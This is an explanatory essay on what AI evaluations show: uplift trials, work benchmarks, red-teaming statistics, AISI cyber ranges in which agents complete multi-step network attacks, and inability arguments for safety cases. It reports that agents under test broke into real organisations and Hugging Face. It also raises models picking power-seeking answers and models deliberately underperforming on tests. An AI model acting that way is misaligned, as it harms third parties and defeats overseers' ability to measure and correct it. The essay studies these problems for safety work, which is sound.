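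Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the group with models ahead. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the internet group's rate is held at 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a success rate with models of about 1.6% to 17%. The result is therefore compatible with models making novices much less likely to succeed or more than doubling their chances.

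Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. Experts and practised forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so "no significant difference" was the most likely result even if the models did double them. The trial therefore doesn't prove that the models gave no help.

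Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In cell culture, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how rare success was, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered one. Still, progress through the steps may matter more than completion for judging misuse risk, because a person who gets further in eight weeks may finish with more time.

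Several causes probably contributed to the gap between written test scores and laboratory results. The tests do not require a steady hand or the ability to spot unhealthy cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some models gave wrong answers, particularly about which genetic fragments to use. How people used the models also mattered, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did not succeed more often at cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

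The trial ran from June to August 2025, mostly with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so blocked requests do not explain the weak result. Stronger models have come out since, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. Hong and colleagues say their figures may not be suitable for estimating the worst case, which matters for developers' thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

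### Near-expert quality and a 2.5% success rate

Two benchmarks that try to resemble paid work more closely gave very different impressions in October 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, reported that the best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work. On the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025), a benchmark of freelance projects, the best AI agent succeeded 2.5% of the time.

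Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks that represent their work. The Remote Labor Index uses whole projects from the freelance market. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects and more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours per project. Many of the projects call for a 3D model, a building design, an animation or audio, and an AI that writes excellent memos may be of little use for these.

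Grading widens the difference. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare the AI's work with that of a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a project counts only if the AI's version is at least as good, by the standard of what a paying client would accept. There is no partial credit, so work can be close to expert quality and still nearly always be rejected. For example, if a project has 20 requirements, the client insists on all of them, and the AI has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, the AI would satisfy the client on 0.9²⁰ of such projects, or 12%.

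The scores have since risen quickly. The newsletter *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) puts the best result in July 2026 at 16.1%, about six times the 2.5% of October 2025. The Decoder attributes the 16.1% to Claude Fable 5, and gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. All three models predate GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, a score of 16.1% has a standard error of 2.4 points, so the improvement is far too large to be luck, and the 2.5% figure was out of date within nine months.

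An all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look sudden. In the example with 20 requirements, an AI that meets each requirement 83% of the time would satisfy the client on 2.4% of projects. At 91%, it would satisfy the client on 15%. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, give some reason to think that the underlying progress is smooth. They collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 work tasks and found broad, continuous improvement, with little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow areas. However, the tasks involve only text, so the study doesn't show whether AI has improved in the same way at 3D modelling and animation.

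Tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't include a client changing the brief partway through. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect real usefulness to tend to rise with scores on such benchmarks, but they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for even a high score to imply that AI could take over a profession. METR suspects that the lesson of its patch study also applies when people interpret scores on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, as a measure of usefulness in human workflows.

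### Scores that were right or too low

Test results have predicted the direction of change better than its size. As models' scores improved, developers got more done with them. Demirer and colleagues found that each generation of tools increased coding activity, and that the gains followed the launches of major models. Software releases increased much less than the amount of code, but that increase also grew with newer tools.

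Some tests have also underestimated how useful a model would be to someone willing to finish its work. While running the first developer trial, Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence from agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several of the same projects without human help. The agents could often write the core of a solution, but they left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A grader who checks only whether the work is ready to merge would fail all of it, though an engineer who could supply the missing parts in 20 minutes might still find it useful.

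Partial credit does not always close the gap between test scores and real work. In the patch study, METR tried a looser standard and counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being ready. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores, so maintainers rejecting nearly finished patches over details did not explain most of the gap. The study did not allow for revision, though people usually revise their patches before maintainers accept them. METR suggests timing agents and people until each has a finished patch. This comparison would also include the hours reviewers spend sending work back.

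## What red-teaming and attack simulations can show

A red team usually begins by asking whether a system will ever do some particular harmful thing. One example is enough to show that it will, even if the input that produced it isn't typical of ordinary use. By contrast, a firm that buys a model to repair its code needs to know how often the repairs are good.

### One success or a thousand failures

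Suppose a shop's chatbot must never give one customer's address to another, and a tester gets it to do so once. If the address is real, the tester has proved that the chatbot can leak an address in the set-up tested. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". The result may not hold for other set-ups. If the shop's live system has a filter that the tested version lacked, that filter might block the leak.

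If the tester instead fails a thousand times, the shop learns much less, because "the chatbot never leaks an address" is a claim about every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of just 20 tokens. Testers can try only a few of them, and attackers will try others. Attackers can also change their approach after each refusal and share what worked.

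When testers search for ways to misuse a model and find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how the testers compare with attackers. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers can in principle assess an existing model's misuse risk if they are better than attackers at finding ways to misuse it. Developers can give testers advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it. Those advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's parameters or somebody steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state. A failed search can therefore be decent evidence about what amateurs will find but poor evidence about what an intelligence agency will.

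### Finding faults and estimating rates

To find faults, a tester should look wherever they seem likely and follow up anything promising, but estimating a rate requires choosing a population of inputs, sampling it at random, and keeping to the plan even when something interesting turns up. Suppose a tester makes 100 varied attempts on the shop's chatbot, notices that questions about late deliveries nearly work, and spends another 100 attempts on those. If 30 of the 200 succeed, the attack success rate is 15%, but it would probably have been higher if the tester had noticed the pattern sooner. The 30 transcripts would still help the shop fix the fault.

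Researchers increasingly use attack success rates to rank systems by safety or attacks by strength. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the rates often can't support such rankings. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which has no definite meaning without a threat model that specifies:

- what counts as a success
- which harmful goals attackers have, and how often they have each one
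- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's information and resources.

Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its own.

Despite its name, an attack success rate is usually the share of goals that the attacker achieved, not the share of attacks that worked, so allowing more attempts at each goal raises it. Huang and colleagues reported a rate of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for an older one, both against Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta. For the older method, they generated one response to each harmful request. For their own, they generated 392 and had a scoring program pick the most promising. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is:

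> 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The newer method may be better, but these two numbers can't show that. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the mistake to comparing two treatments using two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other.

They also repeated part of the experiment, with 49 responses to each request under each of 49 model settings. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the chance that at least one of the 49 succeeded varied widely. For example, if 20 out of 100 requests always succeeded and the other 80 never did, the success rate would be 20% with either one attempt or 49. If each attempt at every request had a 20% chance of success, the rate would still be 20% with one attempt but almost 100% with 49.

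Even when two studies count attempts the same way, their requests may not be harmful. Chu and colleagues reported a success rate of over 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on requests about political activities that OpenAI's policy prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests and found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

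The judge, usually a program that decides whether each response counts as a success, can also make equally safe systems look different. In an example from the same paper, the judge is right about 80% of the responses from both systems, but it makes different kinds of error:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate of attacks | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes that the judge counts | 76% | 90% |
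| Failed attacks that the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Attack success rate that researchers would report, on average | 46% | 60% |

If t is the share of real successes that the judge counts, f is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts, and α is the true rate, then:

> Reported rate = tα + f(1 − α), so α = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

For System B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50, which is correct. Researchers can make this correction only if they have measured the judge's errors separately for each system, and Chouldechova and colleagues find that researchers rarely do this. Judges' errors do differ between systems in practice. Another team had noticed that its judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

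Wrongly counted successes distort the reported success rate most when real ones are rare. If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless responses, the reported rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Someone then has to read the flagged responses to find the real successes.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose a system gets through a long test without a single failure. If the trials are independent and each has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on p:

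> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A system with a higher rate would fail at least once in such a test more than 95% of the time. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in 10 million uses, testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

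Repeated attempts at one request form a cluster, so sending 100 requests 30 times each may provide only as much information as 100 trials. The bound would then rise to about 3%.

The bound applies only to inputs from the population that the testers sampled, so it does not cover an adversary who chooses inputs to cause failures. Suppose one request in 100,000 always makes the system fail. A test with 3,000 random requests would have a 97% chance of including none of these. In 10 million ordinary uses there would be about 100 failures, which the shop might tolerate. But an attacker who found one of these requests could send it repeatedly and make the system fail every time. More random trials would improve the estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use, but they would not show what a determined attacker can do.

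### Forecasting from the worst test queries

A trial with no failures can still contain information about risk. A model might refuse one query every time and another only 99 times in 100, but a tester who tries each query once will probably see two refusals. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger deployment.

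In this invented example, the first two probabilities come from a test and the last two are forecasts:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ |

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent halves. If the testers had tried each query once, they would almost certainly have seen no failures in 1,000 queries. The forecast still implies that 100,000 queries would include one query that fails in one of every ten tries.

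Jones and colleagues use more than two points. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

> ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a straight-line relation among the highest scores:

> log(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n and convert that score back into a probability.

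The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. The tests contained 100 to 1,000 queries, and the simulated deployments contained 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

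Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers instead sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. The researchers also wrote 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants and forecast how likely the worst one was to make a model choose a misaligned answer, such as one that increased its own power. When no tested prompt made that answer more likely than not, the forecasts were off by an average of 14 percentage points.

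Many low-risk queries can add up to a risky deployment. If 500,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this overall risk. With tests of 1,000 queries, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or about twentyfold.

Estimating very small probabilities by repeated sampling takes a very large number of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces that number with importance sampling. The researchers steer a model towards the harmful behaviour to make it common, then weight each response by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If half of the steered model's responses are harmful, and the original was 10,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimate for the original is one harmful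 response in 20,000. Testers can make this estimate without generating 20,000 responses from the original model.

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and their simulated attackers did not adapt, so adversaries remain a problem. They also did not check forecasts for the billions of queries that a popular product receives. A developer can also search for failures directly, by optimising inputs until one causes a failure, but that search may find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use and still miss others. The forecasts are most useful as an early warning, because a developer can tolerate a tenfold error when deciding whether to investigate, but not when showing that a failure is almost impossible.

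### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

Red-teamers can also test whether a model will carry a long task through to the end. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for AI agents to attack. Its range "The Last Ones" represents a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. These are the numbers of complete attacks in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and the later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

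| Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |

(Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier count of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.)

Three successes show that Mythos Preview could complete the attack, but they give only a rough idea of how often it would. The 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10, so these counts alone are weak evidence that the newer version is better. Opus 4.6's ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. It still made considerable progress, completing an average of 16 steps, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview.

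The range is easier to attack than a well-defended network. AISI's experts built it with vulnerabilities arranged in a sequence, so a route to the goal had to exist, and the agents started with access to the network. Nobody was watching for intruders, there were no defensive tools, and the agents faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company.

Other features made the agents' task harder than a real attacker's might be. They had no human help and had to stop after 100 million tokens, when the stronger models were still making progress. A real attacker could also choose the weakest of many networks, and might do serious damage without completing all 32 steps.

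AISI keeps its conclusion close to these conditions. It says that Mythos Preview can, at the least, autonomously attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once somebody has gained network access. It does not claim that the model could attack a well-defended system.

AISI was also careful in interpreting failure. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial control systems. AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

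### A harder range, with some defences

In December 2026, AISI published results from a range with stronger protections and no planted route. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one more run cut short by an unrelated fault.

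The formula for a test with no failures also works when every run succeeds. Twelve successes in 12 runs put the 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate at about 78% in these conditions. Sol's result shows why it is risky to extrapolate from the easier range. Sol had earlier achieved the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but then failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

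AISI, by contrast, underestimated what models could do. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

Zero Energy still wasn't a fully defended network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range had automated protection on individual machines, but no people or AI systems responding to alerts. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The network had no cloud services or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the agents more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though they had no login details.

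AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for the range as AISI ran it, since a larger budget or a human guide could only have improved the results. But the accidental access made the task easier, so the results do not establish a minimum for what the models could do from outside a correctly configured network. AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network in the next version.

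The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the range's design. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, as saying that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

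In another exercise, AISI ran agents against a copy of its own systems with the same defences as the live ones. One basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agents' activity, but this is little evidence of what a staffed security team would catch.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair reply to anyone who predicted immediate disaster from the scores, but it is weaker evidence against the capability itself, because AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off. A criminal using the public version would have to get past those safeguards, gain access to a network, and avoid or outpace its defenders.

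### When agents under test reached real systems

In 2026, some agents attacked real targets during tests. METR reported in August that agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. These incidents show that agents can breach real targets, so the objection that simulated networks are too artificial does not apply to them. They do not show how often such breaches happen. The 700 out of 1,200 cannot be used as a rate because the agents were exchanging messages, so their decisions were not independent and the attack is closer to a single event than to 1,200 trials. Estimating a rate would require counting every test in which an agent could have reached an outside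 system, including those in which it did not. Even then, the rate would apply to agents in cyber tests, and an agent doing ordinary office work might behave quite differently.

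## Arguing that a model cannot do something

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to claim that it is too weak to cause some serious harm, whatever its users try. Safety researchers call the reasoning behind such a claim an inability argument. It starts from tests the model failed, so it needs premises that an argument based on tests the model passed doesn't.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe from an infant even when nobody guards it, but it is safe from an adult in jail only while the jail holds. Likewise, a developer with a sound inability argument doesn't have to rely on filters or on the model's good behaviour, but the argument has to hold for a model with all its restrictions removed.

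### Five premises

The full argument runs as follows:

1. Causing the harm requires a certain capability.
2. A model with that capability would succeed at a proxy task, which testers use because the real task is too dangerous, costly or slow to test.
3. The model failed the proxy task.
4. The testers drew out the model's best performance.
5. Nothing that people add later, such as better tools or more training, will close the gap.

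Write H for "the model can cause the harm", C for "it has the capability" and P for "it can do the proxy task". Then:

> H → C → P. Not P. Therefore not H.

The third and fourth premises together support "not P". The fifth extends that conclusion from the day of the test to the whole period in which people use the model.

The arrows mean that success at the proxy must be necessary for the harm but needn't be sufficient. For example, Clymer and colleagues suggest opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for online piecework, as a proxy. A model that can't do this probably can't support itself financially on the internet, but one that can may still be nowhere near supporting itself. A good test for ruling out a capability is therefore one that any model with that capability would find easy, and passing it may be very weak evidence that a model has the capability.

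*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reduces the argument for an existing model to three assumptions: the testers have considered every relevant route to harm, the proxy tasks are valid, and elicitation (the effort to get the model's best performance) was adequate. Clymer and colleagues add that the model must stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it. They also require the testers to be about as good as malicious users at thinking of ways to cause harm.

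### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work the argument out for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable, a method that the nuclear and aviation industries already use. The template has four stages:

1. State the objective, which is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
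2. Describe risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but no security training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
3. Choose proxy tasks and a threshold for each. Here the tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system.
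4. Run the tests, and show that the testers ran them well.

To set the threshold, Goemans and colleagues would have the developer measure how well non-experts and cybersecurity apprentices do on the challenges with only an internet search. The model passes the safety test if it can't raise a non-expert's performance to an apprentice's level. They admit that volunteers in a study may lack a real attacker's motivation, so even this baseline is uncertain.

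Every stage depends on a side-claim, for example that the challenges resemble the real work of an attack. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", or reasons a claim might fail, such as a developer's incentive under commercial pressure to choose tasks the model does badly on. Writing down the side-claims and defeaters lets a critic attack a particular step. AISI, whose staff helped write the template, calls it a proof of concept and notes that a full safety case would also have to cover matters such as the developer's safety culture. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contains a similar sketch and warns that such a case might not be sufficient or sound even for near-term systems.

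### Routes that bypass the proxy

A model might fail every challenge that involves finding flaws in code, but an attacker could still use it to write an email that convinces an employee to reply with a password. The failures are not evidence about this attack because it doesn't require the skill that the testers measured.

To test more routes, a developer first has to think of them. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes starting with the worst outcomes and looking to precedents such as NotPetya, destructive malware from 2017. Goemans and colleagues instead want developers to test at least the easiest routes to serious harm, because a model that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one.

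That shortcut assumes that models and people find the same tasks hard, which is often untrue. GPT-5, for instance, always succeeded on some of METR's tasks and always failed on others that take people about as long. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about AI systems that act without human direction. Such systems might exploit weaknesses in ways no person would, yet do badly on the proxy task.

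No proxy exists for attacks that resemble nothing seen before. Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer monitor for such attacks after release and withdraw the model if necessary. This is a sensible plan, but it doesn't show that the model is unable to carry out the attacks. They concede that harm might happen faster than monitoring can catch it, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published the model's parameters can't withdraw it.

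Barnett and Thiergart think testers could justify claiming they have covered every route when the worry is misuse by people the testers can match. They see no feasible way to justify that claim for autonomous systems at present.

### What a failed test is worth

Suppose the testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. They test it and it fails. How far the 20% should fall depends on e, the chance that their testing would have revealed the capability if the model had it. Assuming that a model without the capability always fails, Bayes' theorem gives:

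> P(capable, given a failed test) = 0.2(1 − e) / (0.2(1 − e) + 0.8)

The table shows the result for several values of e, along with the same calculation for a starting probability of 60%:

| Chance that testing would reveal the capability | Probability left, starting from 20% | Probability left, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 13% |
| 50% | 11% | 43% |
| 0% | 20% | 60% |

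If the elicitation was good, a failed test lowers the probability that the model can do the task from 20% to 2.4%. If the elicitation would have worked only half the time, the probability falls only to 11%, although the test report might look the same.

Weak proxies lower e too. If a model with the dangerous capability has a 90% chance of also having the proxy skill, and the testers have a 90% chance of eliciting that skill, then e is 81%, and a failed test lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 20% to 4.5%. A second test helps only if it could detect the capability when the first missed it. If two independent tests each detect the capability half the time, failing both lowers the probability from 20% to 5.9%. If both tests use the same poor harness, and the harness is what hides the capability, the probability stays at the 11% left by the first test.

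Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as a possible limit on the probability of a catastrophe. To lower the probability that a model has the capability itself from 20% to 0.1%, testing would have to detect the capability 99.6% of the time when it is present. A developer needn't go that far, since a model can have a dangerous capability without anyone using it to cause a catastrophe, but the figure shows how sensitive a single test would have to be if the argument relied on it alone.

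Nobody knows e exactly, but testers could estimate it by running their procedure on older models that other teams have already shown can do the task. The original CyberSecEval 2 procedure would have done badly on this check, since it missed nearly everything that GPT-4 Turbo could do in Naptime.

When e is low, the conclusion depends almost entirely on what people believed beforehand. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of OpenAI's system card for that model, the blogger Zvi had little confidence that the tests would pick up a new dangerous capability. He still thought the model was unlikely to pose big new risks, based on his overall impression of it and how people were reacting to it. That conclusion may well be right, but the tests provide little support for it.

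### How much elicitation is enough

How much effort testers need to make depends on which attackers they are worried about. According to Goemans and colleagues, limited elicitation may be enough if the risk model assumes an unskilled attacker. For a sophisticated one, testers should use the best methods available: better prompts, tools such as a web browser, purpose-built harnesses and fine-tuning. They should keep revising these on a separate set of practice tasks until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further effort brings little improvement.

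Barnett and Thiergart see a difficulty when the worry is what a model might do by itself. Testers then have no human attacker to measure themselves against, so they have to get close to the true limit of the model's ability. The model might also underperform deliberately, which would make its low score poor evidence of what it can do.

Fine-tuning is the main way to address doubts about elicitation. Experts complete some of the proxy tasks, and testers train the model on records of that work, then test it on tasks it hasn't seen. If the model still fails, the prompt or answer format is unlikely to be the reason. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues called this kind of training the gold standard for inability arguments. They gave less weight to a failure of reinforcement learning, because a model that never succeeds during training gets no reward to learn from.

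Even fine-tuning, the gold standard, can miss a capability. The model may be able to do the task by a different method from the one demonstrated, or the demonstrations may be too few or too similar. An intelligence agency might have a private database of security flaws that makes far better training data than anything the testers have. Clymer and colleagues say researchers don't yet understand well when fine-tuning reliably draws out a capability.

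Fine-tuning can also lead testers to overestimate a model's original abilities, by teaching it something it couldn't do before. For an inability argument, overestimating is safer than underestimating. If attackers can fine-tune the model too, this is hardly an error, because the argument must then cover what they could train the model to do.

### Gains that come later

A test uses the tools available when it is run, but people keep improving harnesses for as long as the model is in use. One early gain came simply from having models write out their reasoning before answering, and Clymer and colleagues expect more such discoveries.

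A developer can respond by watching for improvements and testing again. This works only while it controls the model's parameters, because it must be able to restrict the model if a later test finds the capability. Alternatively, the developer can establish a margin of safety by showing that the model is far from having the capability. To measure the margin, testers give the model easier versions of the dangerous task. If the second-easiest version is the hardest it can complete, the margin is the gap between that version and a real attack. A result reported only as "failed" doesn't establish a margin, because it doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding.

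Past gains are a better guide to how wide the margin should be than a round number. Changing two settings added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games, and Naptime added 66 points to GPT-4 Turbo's first-attempt score. Either gain would have taken the model past a danger threshold set 20 points above its original score.

The fifth premise is even harder to defend when developers use tests of current models to decide whether to train the next one. They look for precursors, simpler abilities that should appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop when they find them. Suppose a developer tests a model each time the computation used in training doubles. A precursor appears at 1.2 times the starting amount and the dangerous capability at 1.8 times. The test at the starting amount finds neither, and the test at twice that amount finds both.

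Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind such forecasts, including that the precursor must come first, that the gap is large enough to detect, and that testers track improvements in data and algorithms as well as computation. They say nobody can currently justify the first two of these rigorously.

Margins also shrink as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as strong when the margin is large, but doubt that these arguments will last. A system that could automate half the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the capabilities on any list of dangerous ones. Developers would then have to argue that their controls hold, or that the model won't misuse what it can do.

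### How developers have used their results

In 2025, critics complained that the leading developers published test results and declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat the human experts on most of its biology tests, yet OpenAI judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for high risk. Google DeepMind gave a reason for clearing Gemini 2.5 Pro on weapons but did not say what result would have changed that decision. Of the five premises, the developers gave readers the third and left them to guess the first two.

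The critics also thought that the elicitation was often weak and that outsiders couldn't tell how weak. Google DeepMind's own figures show that elicitation can greatly change a result. Its score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

Developers have changed their practice in ways that address part of this problem. Some now take precautions without waiting for proof of danger. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for them. Developers have also begun to spell out their arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its reasoning about misaligned models as numbered claims, so a reader who disagrees can dispute a particular one. The claims include that the threat modelling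 is sufficient, and they are followed by a list of limitations, such as the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale.

At the same time, clear pass marks have become less important. *Section 2*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes how Anthropic's policy of February 2026 put less weight on tests that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Models were getting top scores on many of these tests, and a test that a model has passed can't support a claim that the model lacks the capability.

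### CB-1 but not CB-2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic bases this on Opus 5.5 differing only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, across its tests, and not improving on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts.

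This argument at least has a premise that connects the results to the verdict. But it relies heavily on the earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model expresses some uncertainty about that judgement. Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2, but objected that the judgement depended on a few human experts and that no outside party had checked it.

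Anthropic often argues that a model lacks a capability by comparing it with another model. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research because it found Sonnet 5 less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This is a good argument if Mythos 5 really lacks the capability and the tests cover what matters, but any mistake about Mythos 5 carries over to Sonnet 5. The comparison is less reassuring when a model equals or slightly exceeds the one it is compared with, because a series of modest improvements can cross a threshold without any single comparison looking alarming. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts such a comparison for Opus 5, provided that its lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. He also complains that Opus 5 had reached the top of the autonomy tests, so Anthropic had to judge by impressions.

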